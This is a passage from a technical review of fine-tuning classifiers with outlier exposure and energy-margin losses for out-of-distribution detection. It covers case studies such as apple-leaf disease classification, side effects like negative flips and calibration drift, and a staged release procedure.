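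Applying SAM to every layer did even more damage. On ResNetv2-101, it reduced the share of missed OOD images to 28.6% but lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. On a vision transformer, fifty updates, which take only minutes, lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 0.8%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore apply SAM's weight changes only to the normalisation layers, which kept accuracy within one point of the original on both networks.

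### Choosing the learning rate and when to stop

Published fine-tuning runs vary widely in length, but most start at a learning rate far below that of the original training.

| Study and ID data | Original training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 epochs from 0.1 | 10 epochs from 0.001 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Places365 | Existing model | 5 epochs from 0.0001 |
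| Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 epochs from 0.1 | 10 epochs from 0.001 |
| Isaac-Medina and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | 100 epochs | 20 epochs from 0.001 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, ImageNet-1K | Existing model | 50 updates at 0.001 |

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses an initial learning rate of 0.005 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 for ImageNet-1K, so a rate that works on a small dataset may be far too high for a large one. The right rate also depends on the optimiser. In the 50-update experiment with Adam, the energy score failed to detect 68.3% of OOD images, barely better than with no fine-tuning. But on CLIP, with 16 labelled images per class, Adam did much better than SGD.

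If the learning rate is too high, accuracy on ID validation images usually drops sharply within the first few hundred updates. It may recover later, but by then training has overwritten some of the original features, and the run has become a worse version of retraining. It is better to measure accuracy several times during the first epoch, because a check at the end could miss the drop.

To find out why accuracy fell, the developer can repeat the start of the run without the outlier loss. If accuracy still falls, the problem is probably the learning rate or the image preprocessing. If accuracy holds, the outlier loss is too strong or the outliers contain in-distribution images. A learning rate that is too low is easier to recognise, because both accuracy and the outlier loss barely change.

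When fine-tuning runs too long, the loss on training outliers keeps falling while detection on validation outliers levels off or gets worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that long fine-tuning harmed detection and suggest that their shuffled images were not varied enough. The network may have kept getting better at recognising shuffled patches after it had learned everything useful from them.

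If detection peaks at epoch 3 of a 10-epoch run, keeping that version is a reasonable first step, but a run planned for three epochs would produce a different model. On a cosine schedule, the learning rate after three of ten epochs is still 79% of its starting value, so the weights haven't settled, whereas in a three-epoch run it would have fallen almost to zero. Repeating the run with the shorter schedule takes less than two minutes at the CIFAR-10 speed above, and the developer can keep whichever version does better on the validation data.

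## How well fine-tuned detectors work on harder cases

Many of the largest improvements from fine-tuning come from fairly easy tests, such as distinguishing photographs of animals and vehicles from house numbers. Results are much less consistent when OOD inputs closely resemble the model's own classes or have little in common with the training outliers.

### A complete retrofit: diseased apple leaves

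Devesh Shah's *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* compares several kinds of detection on a single task, plant-disease classification. The dataset has 15,675 photographs of apple leaves in five classes, one for healthy leaves and four for diseases. Shah trained a ResNet-18 on these classes and fine-tuned copies of it with 1,600 outliers from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to mislabel with high confidence. The OOD test sets were 8,189 photographs of flowers (the near-OOD set), 8,041 of cars and 5,640 of textures.

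Each cell of the table gives the AUROC, followed by FPR95.

| Method | Flowers | Cars | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, frozen model | 41.5% / 100.0% | 48.2% / 100.0% | 77.5% / 94.2% |
| Energy score, frozen model | 40.4% / 99.6% | 51.6% / 99.5% | 77.7% / 95.6% |
| Separate output for each class | 79.4% / 74.5% | 75.1% / 90.4% | 84.4% / 66.0% |
| OE fine-tuning | 82.6% / 84.7% | 87.3% / 55.1% | 93.3% / 27.6% |
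| Energy-margin fine-tuning | 95.2% / 21.2% | 93.8% / 30.6% | 94.2% / 23.1% |
| WOODS | 76.2% / 84.7% | 77.7% / 85.8% | 87.4% / 59.7% |
| Added OOD class | 99.9% / 0.1% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% |

Energy-margin fine-tuning was clearly the best of the three methods that start from the finished classifier. Shah doesn't say which group counts as positive in FPR95. The scores are higher for OOD inputs, so FPR95 is probably the share of leaves wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. On that reading, catching 95% of the flowers would mean flagging about 660 of the 3,135 test leaves after energy-margin fine-tuning, and about 2,660 after OE. Few growers would accept a detector that flags most of their leaves, even with OE's respectable AUROC of 82.6%.

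The method in the third row uses no outliers. It replaces softmax with five separate yes-or-no outputs, so the model can give every class a low score at once. On flowers, it came close to OE in AUROC and had a lower FPR95. It also beat WOODS, which had the outliers mixed into its wild data. About half of that wild data was OOD. Shah expects the proportion in real logs to be even higher, but it is probably much lower for most deployed classifiers.

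#### A better baseline

Using MSP as the baseline overstates the benefit of fine-tuning here. Shah also measured the distance from each image's features to those of its five nearest training leaves. With the unchanged classifier, this score had an AUROC of 81% on flowers. OE's 82.6% is barely higher, and measured against this baseline, the gain from energy-margin fine-tuning shrinks from about 54 points to 14. The nearest-neighbour score rose to 98% after energy-margin fine-tuning, so the training improved the features as well as the logits.

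The passage with these figures gives MSP an AUROC of 58% on flowers, not 41.5%. One of the two numbers is probably a mistake, since they add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if someone had reversed the sign of the score. MSP is a weak baseline with either number.

In one example, the original model gave an image of a flower a near-certain diagnosis. After energy-margin fine-tuning, the flower had an energy of −1.4, compared with −9.4 for a diseased leaf. In a model with five classes, five equal logits of about −0.2 would produce an energy of −1.4, so the model no longer strongly matched the flower to any of the diseases.

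#### How hard the flower test is

Flowers may not be a very hard test for this model. After energy-margin fine-tuning, they had the highest AUROC of the three test sets, even though flowers look more like leaves than cars do. All the ID images are photographs of apple leaves taken in the field, while the outliers and the test images come from general photo collections. A network could therefore do well by learning what orchard photographs look like. Cappio Borlino and colleagues take their ID and OOD test images from the same collection to avoid this kind of problem.

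A harder test would use leaves from other crops, which Shah mentions as likely inputs, or apple leaves with a disease outside the five classes. The original dataset includes some rarer classes, but Shah removed them to simplify the task. The 95.2% is best read as a result for photographs of things other than leaves, and the detector's performance on unfamiliar leaves is unknown.

### Why the added class did best

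The model with an added OOD class was nearly perfect on all three test sets. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* excludes it from the comparison and treats it as an approximate upper bound because it had labelled OOD examples from the start. But it had no more information about OOD inputs than OE and energy-margin fine-tuning, which used the same 1,600 images and also require labels showing which images are outliers.

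The training differed in several ways, any of which could explain part of the lead. This model started again from the ImageNet weights and had a sixth output. It also used separate yes-or-no outputs, which had already raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4% without any outliers. OE fine-tuning used a much lower learning rate than the original training.

Two more runs would help separate the effect of restarting from the effect of the added class. One would restart from the ImageNet weights with the energy-margin loss, and the other would add a sixth output to the finished classifier and fine-tune it. Shah tried training with OE from the start, but it didn't converge stably on a dataset of this size. This suggests that restarting isn't enough by itself and that the added class matters. The paper gives no result for adding the class to the finished model.

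Hendrycks and colleagues, however, found that classifiers with an added reject class were worse at detection than ordinary classifiers, even when both were trained with outliers. The apple task may suit an added class unusually well. Apple leaves look rather alike, so the model needs to learn only one boundary between leaves and everything else, whereas the classes of a general image classifier have much less in common.

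Retraining a model this small from scratch would take little compute. Standard training ran for 25 epochs on about 8,500 images, and Shah ran all of the experiments on a single Apple M2 chip. A team that has its labelled data and can replace the model could reasonably test an added class alongside fine-tuning.

### Keeping the training stable

Shah found that the learning rate mattered more than any other setting. When it was too high, the detection loss dominated training before classification had stabilized. With OE, a high learning rate and a heavy outlier weight made the model give nearly uniform probabilities to leaves as well as outliers. With the energy-margin loss, no useful gap formed between leaves and outliers. The remedy was to start from the trained classifier, lower the learning rate and begin with a warm-up period for classification.

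WOODS was the hardest to train. In the first experiments, the penalty for exceeding its false-alarm limit kept rising. The penalty weight passed 20, validation accuracy collapsed by 20%, and the energy of leaves climbed from −8 towards 0, the border between ID and OOD. Shah fixed this in three ways:

- cutting the step size of the multipliers that enforce the limits from 0.1 to 0.001,
- raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%,
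- capping the penalty weight at 5, which the original method doesn't do.

The second change makes the task easier as well as more stable, so an operator who can't accept 10% false alarms would need another fix.

Shah tried only a few settings for each method and reports the best one, without saying how much results vary across repeated runs. Energy-margin fine-tuning's 12.6-point lead over OE on flowers is large, but the one-point difference on textures could easily be due to chance.

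### New classes that resemble the known ones

The original OE experiments include harder tests than the flowers, and some of the results were much worse than the averages suggest. For the scene classifier trained on Places365, OE cut the average false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 63.5% to 28.2%. But when the OOD inputs were scenes from 69 categories the model wasn't trained to classify, the rate went from 87.3% to 87.5%. In the earlier example with 9,900 ID inputs, catching 95 of 100 of these scenes would cause about 8,660 false alarms.

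The table shows four tests by Hendrycks and colleagues in which the OOD images were fairly close to the ID data.

| ID data | OOD test images | Training outliers | False alarms, MSP | False alarms, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | Other ImageNet photographs | 67.3% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Varied web photographs | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Varied web photographs | 64.9% | 62.1% |
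| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | ImageNet photographs | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The first and last rows both used outliers from ImageNet, which mainly contains pictures of objects, animals and plants. For Tiny ImageNet, the test images also came from ImageNet, so the model had trained on many similar photographs, though not on the test classes. For Places365, training on the outliers made the model unsure about objects such as teapots, which is little help in recognising that a kind of room is unfamiliar.

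Both CIFAR classifiers used the same web photographs, so the photographs don't explain the difference between the two CIFAR rows. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so a new object is more likely to resemble one of them. OE hardly changed the CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images (75.4% before and 75.7% after), and the AUPR fell from 34.3% to 32.6%.

#### Whether the misses are real mistakes

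Whether some of these cases are failures depends on what the classes mean. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* gives the example of a leopard shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a class for cats. It isn't obvious that the model should reject the leopard, and some users would be glad to have it labelled as a cat. A test that counts the leopard as OOD may penalise a reasonable answer.

The objection is much weaker for classifiers of bird species or aircraft models, where an unknown class is clearly distinct from the known ones. OE made near-OOD detection slightly worse there too. Changing the loss didn't reliably help. Compared with MSP, energy-margin fine-tuning raised the share of near-OOD images detected by 1.0 points for aircraft but lowered it by 1.8 points for butterflies and 3.3 points for birds.

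Concentrating on the hardest outliers didn't help either, and lowered near-OOD detection by 3.1 points for aircraft and 2.3 for birds. Filtering had removed all pictures of birds and aircraft from the outlier collection, so even its hardest examples were probably not very close to the known classes.

#### Outliers closer to the known classes

Better training outliers improve detection. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes an experiment with two CIFAR-100 classifiers and three sets of training outliers: house numbers, CIFAR-10, and generated images designed to be close to the CIFAR-100 classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which was not used in training, detection improved most with the generated images and least with the house numbers.

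Such outliers are hard to find. *BootOOD* (2025) warns that even a carefully chosen collection may not match the fine distinctions in the original task, and proposes making artificial outliers from the features of ID images. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on the idea of blending outliers with ID images, but mixes their logits instead, to make the model's outputs change more smoothly near the known classes.

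Fine-tuning can also fail to help when the test inputs look nothing like the outliers used in training. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with OE, using natural photographs as outliers, and it got better at detecting most kinds of new class but not handwritten digits. But Hendrycks and colleagues used natural photographs to teach a house-number classifier to detect emojis. House numbers vary much less than the CIFAR-10 classes, so learning to reject photographs may have been enough to make that model reject almost anything that wasn't a number.

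### Outlier Exposure on larger datasets

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* raises the most serious doubts about OE. OE worked extremely well on CIFAR-10, where using 300,000 random web images as outliers raised the average AUROC of MSP over six OOD sets from 93.4% to 98.6%. Wang, Vaze and Han then tested OE on larger images and on new classes chosen for their similarity to the known ones.

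These tests used a ResNet-50, with the largest logit as the score. The two outlier collections were Places, which contains scenes, and YFCC-15M, a much larger set of general photographs. Each table cell gives two AUROCs, first for new classes that differ more from the known ones, then for those that differ less.

| ID data | Ordinary training | OE with Places | OE with YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
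| ImageNet-1K | 80.3% / 75.1% | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.4% / 72.6% |
| Birds | 88.3% / 79.3% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 75.2% / 70.3% |
| Cars | 94.0% / 82.2% | 91.0% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 71.3% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% / 82.6% | 88.4% / 79.2% | 74.2% / 66.6% |

OE with Places helped a little on ImageNet-1K. In every other case, OE did harm, and the larger collection always did more of it.

#### The distance explanation

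Wang, Vaze and Han attribute this to the distance between the training outliers and the test images. They measured the average distance, in feature space, from OOD test images to their nearest neighbours among the outliers, and found that detection got worse as this distance rose. A second measure, which compares the feature distributions of the two sets, showed the same pattern. The nearest neighbours of OOD images tended to be outliers in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but often were not with the larger datasets.

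YFCC-15M did no better than the 300,000 random images as the outlier set for CIFAR-10. The ID data was the same in both cases, so the size of the classification task can't explain the result. It fits the finding that the variety and relevance of outliers matter more than their number.

Distance may be only part of the explanation. YFCC-15M is a huge collection of general photographs, so it probably contains many birds, cars and aircraft, including some of the known types. If those pictures stayed in the outlier set, OE would have trained the models to be unsure about their own classes. That would explain why YFCC-15M did more damage than Places, which contains scenes. The remedy would then be to remove pictures of the known types from the outlier set rather than to look for closer outliers.

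#### Is scale really the problem?

Other results suggest that large images and datasets aren't an obstacle in themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their Places365 classifier on 1.8 million photographs, and OE cut its false-alarm rate on ImageNet-1K images from 86.3% to 65.3%. OE also made the bird classifier in *Mixture Outlier Exposure* much better at far-OOD detection, and that classifier was a ResNet-50, like the one Wang, Vaze and Han used.

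The tests on larger datasets differed from the CIFAR-10 tests in kind as well as size. The six CIFAR-10 sets contained things like house numbers and textures, whereas the larger tests used new bird species and car models. Wang, Vaze and Han also ran smaller tests in which the new classes came from the same dataset as the known ones. In these tests, OE raised the AUROC of MSP from 91.8% to 96.3% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 79.8% to 78.7% on Tiny ImageNet. The similarity between new and known classes and the choice of outliers therefore probably matter more than scale.

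Wang, Vaze and Han trained their CIFAR-10 models from scratch and didn't compare OE training with a short fine-tuning run. Brief fine-tuning might do less damage because it changes the features less, but the model would still learn from the same outliers. These mixed results are consistent with those of Zhang and colleagues, who tested nearly 40 methods and found none that was always the best across datasets.

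### Text classifiers

OE improved all three text classifiers that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, which were small recurrent networks. The outliers were the Wikipedia sentences described earlier. The table gives the share of ID texts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 90% of OOD texts, averaged over ten test sets.

| Classifier | False alarms, MSP | False alarms, OE | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, OE |
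|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Questions, 50 types | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

The test texts covered much more than encyclopaedia prose, including emails, restaurant reviews, blog posts and image captions, but they all came from different sources than the ID texts. None of these tests measured whether the newsgroup classifier could detect a new topic from the same newsgroups, which would be the closest equivalent of an unfamiliar bird species. The question classifier may also have been able to succeed by flagging any text that wasn't a question, because Wikipedia sentences are rarely questions and most of the test texts weren't questions either.

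One of the successes is debatable. For the film-review classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues counted reviews from IMDB, another film-review collection, as OOD, and OE cut the false-alarm rate from 83.1% to 32.6%. But IMDB reviews are also positive or negative, so the classifier could still label them correctly. Flagging them would help a company that wants to know when reviews come from a new source, but it would be a mistake for one that only wants to sort reviews.

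Fine-tuning improved detection much more for a language model that predicts whole words than for one that predicts single characters. Hendrycks and colleagues tested both kinds, each trained on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The average false-alarm rate at 90% detection fell from 48.5% to 1.0% for the word model, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for the character model, whose rate on blog posts stayed at 100%. The outliers used for fine-tuning came from Wikipedia in both cases, so their similarity to the test texts can't explain the difference.

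All of these models are far smaller and older than current language models. The BERT results described earlier are more relevant to a modern text classifier, and there too, training with outside text helped when the OOD inputs came from other sources.

### Driving scenes and skin lesions

Tests in more specialised settings are another reason for caution. *When Does Score Fusion Help?*, a study of detection for camera and lidar sensors, describes a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with OE for five epochs, using 20,000 driving scenes per epoch as outliers. The outlier loss converged as intended, but the study reports a negative result for detectors based on feature distances.

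This is plausible because OE trains only the output probabilities and doesn't require ID features to stay in the compact clusters that Mahalanobis distance works best with. But fine-tuning doesn't always harm distance scores, since the energy-margin loss improved the nearest-neighbour score on the apple leaves. A team that uses a distance score should measure it again after fine-tuning, with averages and covariances calculated from the new features. Detection can get worse when these statistics don't match the test features. In the same driving study, randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the test images, while keeping statistics from unaltered ones, lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by an average of 12.1 points.

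Realistic near-OOD inputs can be very hard to detect. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, the OOD inputs were photographs of skin conditions that the model had no class for. MSP had an AUROC of 50.2%, no better than chance. Entropy reached 51.5% and the energy score 59.9%, and all three had an FPR95 of about 97%. Detection was this poor even though the photographs came from a different collection than the ID images, which often makes detection easier.

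The audit used one fixed model, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have helped. Ordinary web photographs would probably make poor outliers for this task, for the same reason that photographs of objects didn't help the scene classifier. A hospital would do better with pictures of skin conditions outside the model's classes. It would also need to leave some of those conditions out of training and save them for the final test.

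## Side effects on the original model and checks before release

Fine-tuning with outliers changes the weights the model uses to classify ordinary inputs, so it can improve detection but make classification worse. In the main published tests, average accuracy barely changed. But average accuracy can stay stable even when many individual predictions go from right to wrong, and it doesn't include familiar inputs that the detector now rejects.

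### Changes in average accuracy

Lower is better in the first two rows of the table, and higher is better in the last.

| Task and measure | Original | OE | Energy margin | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error | 5.16% | 5.32% | 4.87% | – |
| CIFAR-100, error | 24.04% | 24.30% | 24.58% | – |
| Apple leaves, balanced accuracy | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.3% | 91.6% |

The CIFAR figures come from Liu and colleagues. Each CIFAR test set has 10,000 images, so on CIFAR-10, OE added 16 mistakes and energy-margin fine-tuning removed 29. Their text gives the energy model's error as 4.98% instead of the 4.87% in their table, which would mean 18 fewer mistakes. On CIFAR-100, OE added 26 mistakes and energy-margin fine-tuning added 54.

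The apple-leaf figures come from *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*. The energy-margin model, the best detector of the three, lost 1.1 points. Shah suggests that training with outliers may sometimes act as a mild regulariser, which discourages overfitting, but OE's gain of 0.2 points amounts to only a few leaves and is weak evidence for this.

Longer training with outliers can lower accuracy much more. Gupta and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-100 in five stages, adding 20 classes at each stage and keeping all the earlier data. Adding OE lowered average accuracy across the stages from 74.61% to 70.96%. They trained for 200 epochs per stage, starting at a learning rate of 0.1, so this was closer to retraining than to a short fine-tuning run.

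### Why the two objectives conflict

The classification loss and OE conflict when an ID image and an outlier have similar features. Suppose a ten-class model represents some cats and some leopards almost identically, and these features are equally common among the ID images and the outliers. With a loss weight of λ, the ideal probability of "cat" for both animals is

(1 + λ/10) / (1 + λ)

This is 92% for a weight of 0.1, 70% for the usual 0.5 and 40% for a weight of 2. With an MSP threshold of 0.62, the detector would accept both cats and leopards at the first two weights and reject both at the third, so raising the weight enough to catch the leopards also rejects the cats.

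"Cat" stays the top class at every OE loss weight, because OE pushes predictions towards all ten classes equally. An ideal classifier would therefore lose confidence but no accuracy. In a real network, the same parameters process every image, so an update that lowers the "cat" logit for leopards can also lower it for an unusual cat that the model only just classified correctly.

Another problem with the energy-margin loss is that its ID term ignores the labels. Suppose the original model gives a picture of a cat a 90% probability of "dog" and 10% of "cat", with an energy of −11.19. With an ID margin of −23 and a weight of 0.1, the energy term pushes the "dog" logit up with a strength of 2.13, while the classification loss pushes it down with a strength of 0.90. The net upward push is 1.23 for "dog" and 1.14 for "cat", so at first the mistake gets slightly worse. If the probabilities are the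 same when the energy reaches −17, the net upward push is 0.18 for "dog" and 1.02 for "cat", so the classification loss can correct the mistake. A less negative ID margin reduces this effect.

### Predictions that become wrong

A negative flip is an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of these inputs divided by the size of the whole test set. To count them, the developer runs both models on the same labelled images and sorts the results into four groups by whether each model was right.

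Liu and colleagues don't report flips. This invented example matches their CIFAR-10 totals for energy-margin fine-tuning:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,384 | 100 |
| Old model wrong | 129 | 387 |

The new model corrects 129 of the old model's mistakes but makes 100 new ones, a negative flip rate of 1%. It makes 29 fewer mistakes overall, but a user whose photographs used to get the right label will notice the new mistakes more than the corrections.

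The counts also help show whether the net change could be due to chance. If each of the 229 changed results were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between gains and losses would typically be about 15, the square root of 229. The actual difference of 29 is nearly twice that, which is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of an improvement. If only 29 results had changed, all of them corrections, the evidence would be overwhelming.

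Models with equal accuracy can often disagree. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks trained on ImageNet-1K from different random starts. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would turn correct predictions into errors on 5.2% of all images.

Fine-tuning from the old weights can still cause negative flips, as Yan and colleagues found when they fine-tuned old models on additional data or classes. A short run with outliers is a smaller change, so it should cause fewer. Comparing it with the run without the outlier loss shows how many flips the outliers cause, and also helps to explain a fall in accuracy.

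### Reducing newly wrong predictions

Ordinary distillation from the old model reduces negative flips but also preserves the old mistakes. Yan and colleagues' remedy, focal distillation, copies the old model more strongly where it was right. For each training image, it adds the penalty

[α + β · (1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0)] · D

where D measures the difference between the two models' outputs. With α = 1 and β = 5, an image that the old model classified correctly counts six times as much as one it got wrong.

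They tested this on ImageNet-1K by training a second ResNet-18 to replace one with an error of 30.24%. D was half the squared distance between the logits.

| Training of the replacement | Error | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Only images the old model got right (α = 0, β = 1) | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| Ordinary distillation (α = 1, β = 0) | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 30.47% | 2.35% |
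| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 20) | 33.55% | 6.94% |

Focal distillation removed nearly two-thirds of the flips and added 0.18 points of error, but too large a β was worse than no distillation. Simply giving more weight to the images the old model got right reduced flips slightly on ImageNet-1K but raised them from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist, a collection of animal and plant photographs. Averaging 16 networks reduced flips to 1.70%, but only when the old model was also an average of 16, so it doesn't help someone who already has a single finished model.

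Yan and colleagues did not combine focal distillation with an outlier loss. Focal distillation should be fairly compatible with OE if the developer applies it only to ID images. Matching logits would conflict with the energy margin, because raising all ten logits of an ID image by 12 would lower its energy as intended but also add 720 to D. Yan and colleagues' other version of D compares softmax outputs, which such a shift doesn't affect. It reduced flips almost as much (to 2.50%), but only when they divided the logits by a large temperature, such as 100, before softmax.

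### Calibration

Fine-tuning can make a model's probabilities less trustworthy even if its predicted classes stay the same. Hendrycks and colleagues found that OE improved calibration, but they tested on equal numbers of ID and OOD images and counted every prediction on an OOD image as wrong. They adjusted each model's temperature on held-out ID images before measuring calibration. OE lowered the calibration error, a root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, from 19.4% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.7% to 8.2% on CIFAR-100.

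A model could narrow the gap between its confidence and accuracy on a mixture of ID and OOD images without improving on the ID images. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident and 95% accurate on ID images, and 60% confident on OOD images, where every prediction counts as wrong. On an equal mixture, its average confidence is 77.5% and its accuracy is 47.5%, a gap of 30 points. If OE lowers its confidence on OOD images to 20%, the gap shrinks to 10 points.

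When only 1% of inputs are OOD, the same change shrinks the gap from 0.6 to 0.2 points. If confidence on ID images fell from 95% to 92% while accuracy stayed the same, that drop would then matter far more. The developer should therefore measure calibration both on ID images alone and on a mixture like the one expected in use.

If confidence on ID images no longer matches accuracy, refitting the temperature on held-out ID images often helps and never changes the top class. The energy score should still use the unscaled logits, since Liu and colleagues found that high temperatures made ID and OOD energies harder to distinguish. Hendrycks and colleagues also rescaled the probabilities so that 1/K became zero, where K is the number of classes. This lowered the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model's calibration error on a mixture of ID and OOD images to 6.7%. But it can make calibration on ID images worse,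 because in a two-class model it would turn a well-calibrated confidence of 95% into 90%.

### Rare classes

A small drop in average accuracy can come from a large drop in one class. In the apple-leaf test set, 237 of the 3,135 images show powdery mildew. If the energy-margin model's 1.1-point drop in balanced accuracy came entirely from this class, accuracy on it would have fallen by 5.5 points, or 13 images, while ordinary accuracy would have fallen by only 0.4 points. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* doesn't report accuracy by class, so the drop may instead have been spread evenly.

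Outliers that resemble a rare class lower the model's confidence more than outliers that resemble a common one. Suppose OE has a weight of 0.5 and 10% of the outliers have the same features as mildewed leaves. Mildew makes up 8% of the data, so the ideal probability for a mildewed leaf drops to about 69%. If the same number of outliers resembled scab, which makes up 31%, the ideal probability for a scabbed leaf would be about 89%. Shah sampled rare classes more often during training so that all five appeared about equally often, which in this example would raise the figure for mildew to 84%.

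False alarms can also concentrate in one class. A threshold that rejects 5% of the test leaves rejects about 157 of them. If 60 of those 157 were mildewed, the detector would reject a quarter of all mildewed leaves and only 3% of the others. The system would be much less useful to a grower with a mildew problem, even though its overall false-alarm rate was as planned. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class can even out the false-alarm rates, but the detector will then miss more OOD inputs that the classifier mistakes for mildew.

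### Familiar inputs under changed conditions

Some unusual inputs are valid, such as a leaf photographed at dusk or with a new phone. Fine-tuning can make the detector reject more of them, particularly if the outliers include altered ID images, as with the rotated microscope slides mentioned earlier.

The validation data can cause the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues tuned OE partly on ID images with speckle noise, inverted colours or shuffled patches, which they counted as OOD. This avoids the need to collect real OOD images. But tuning this way favours detectors that reject noisy photographs, so a team should leave out any alteration that its users' pictures might contain.

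If the original training included blur and colour changes to prepare the classifier for poor photographs, as it did for the apple leaves, fine-tuning should keep applying them to the ID images. Otherwise the model is no longer trained on blurred leaves, while any blurry outliers train it to treat blur as a sign of OOD data.

To test for this, the developer can collect a few hundred labelled images taken under new conditions and run both models on them, each with its own threshold. If the old detector rejects 12% of them and the new one 30%, fine-tuning has made the system less useful for those users. Accuracy alone may not reveal the problem, because the classifier could still label every rejected image correctly.

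Predictions can also become more fragile. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of negative flips to robustness. A new model may still classify an input correctly but misclassify it after a small perturbation that didn't fool the old model. A developer can check for a simpler version of this problem by counting negative flips on slightly blurred or darkened copies of the test images.

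### A release procedure

The team should decide what it will accept before it sees any results, for example at most 50 negative flips per 10,000 inputs and no loss above two points in any class. It can then proceed as follows:

1. Run the old and new models on the same labelled ID images, which must have played no part in training or in choosing the settings. Count negative flips, overall and by class, and measure calibration.
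2. Set the new model's threshold on one set of ID images and check its false-alarm rate on another, again by class.
3. Test detection on kinds of OOD input that appeared in neither training nor tuning. Look at the result for each kind separately.
4. Repeat the accuracy and false-alarm checks on familiar classes under changed conditions.
5. Run both models side by side on live inputs, but show users only the old model's answers.
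6. Release the new model to a small share of users first, and keep the old one ready.

To compare the two models' accuracy in the fifth step, an expert only has to label the inputs on which they disagree, because when both predict the same class, they are right or wrong together. If they disagree on 150 of 10,000 inputs, the expert labels just those 150. The expert should also look at inputs that only one of the detectors flagged, and at a sample of those that neither flagged, to find OOD inputs that both missed.

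To make the change reversible, the team has to store the old weights together with their threshold, temperature and any feature statistics. Restoring the weights alone can make the detector unusable. In the earlier example, fine-tuning moved the energy threshold from −8 to −20, so a detector using the old weights with the new threshold would flag almost every input as out-of-distribution.

The next table lists what the checks may reveal and what to try first.

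| Problem | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The outlier loss is too strong | Accuracy falls, but not in a run without outliers | Lower its weight, or use a less extreme ID margin |
| Predictions have changed needlessly | Many negative flips with stable accuracy | Shorten the run, add focal distillation, or use two models |
| Confidence has drifted | Confidence and accuracy differ on ID images | Refit the temperature |
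| A rare class suffers | Its accuracy falls or its false alarms rise | Sample it more often and remove outliers that resemble it |
| The detector rejects valid inputs | False alarms rise for a new camera or poor light | Add labelled examples and remove similar alterations from the outliers |
| Detection doesn't carry over | Good results on validation outliers, poor ones on new kinds | Use more varied outliers |
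| The threshold doesn't fit live data | The false-alarm rate is far from the planned one | Reset it on recent ID inputs |

After any of these changes, the team has to repeat the earlier checks. If it has already used the final test images to choose between versions, it also needs new test images.

### Keeping the original for predictions

If negative flips are unacceptable, the team can keep the original model for predictions and use the fine-tuned copy only as a detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues' results suggest that this need not make detection worse.

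The main drawback is having to store and run a second network. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, which take up roughly 100 MB at four bytes each, so two networks need about 200 MB. If one pass takes 10 milliseconds, running the two models in turn takes 20. Running them at the same time on separate hardware takes about 10, but still doubles the computation. For a large language model, doubling either the memory or the computation may be impractical.

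The original and fine-tuned models can share computation if fine-tuning leaves the early layers frozen. If those layers account for 60% of the computation, for example, the system can run them once and then run both versions of the remaining layers, which adds 40% to the original model's computation instead of 100%. Low-rank adapters save memory because the two models share all of their large weight matrices, but they save little time if they begin in the early layers, because the models' features differ from there on.

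Using a second model as the detector still requires checks on false alarms. The detector can reject too many mildewed leaves or photographs from a new camera, and users won't get an answer for those images, however accurate the original classifier is.

### When the base model changes again

After any later update to the classifier, the team has to reset the detector's threshold and recompute any feature statistics it uses. Gupta and colleagues found that simple scores based on the model's outputs, such as MSP, energy and the largest logit, held up best over a series of updates. Mahalanobis distance did much worse in most cases, probably in part because their benchmark calculated statistics only for the newest classes at each stage and left the older ones unchanged. A team that still has its ID data can recompute the statistics for every class.

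Including OE in every update can help or seriously harm the model, depending on how the update preserves what the model has already learned. The table shows results for the same five-stage CIFAR-100 task, but without access to all of the earlier data. Accuracy and the AUROC of MSP are averages over the stages, and the OOD images come from classes the model had not yet learned.

| Update method | Accuracy without OE | Accuracy with OE | AUROC without OE | AUROC with OE |
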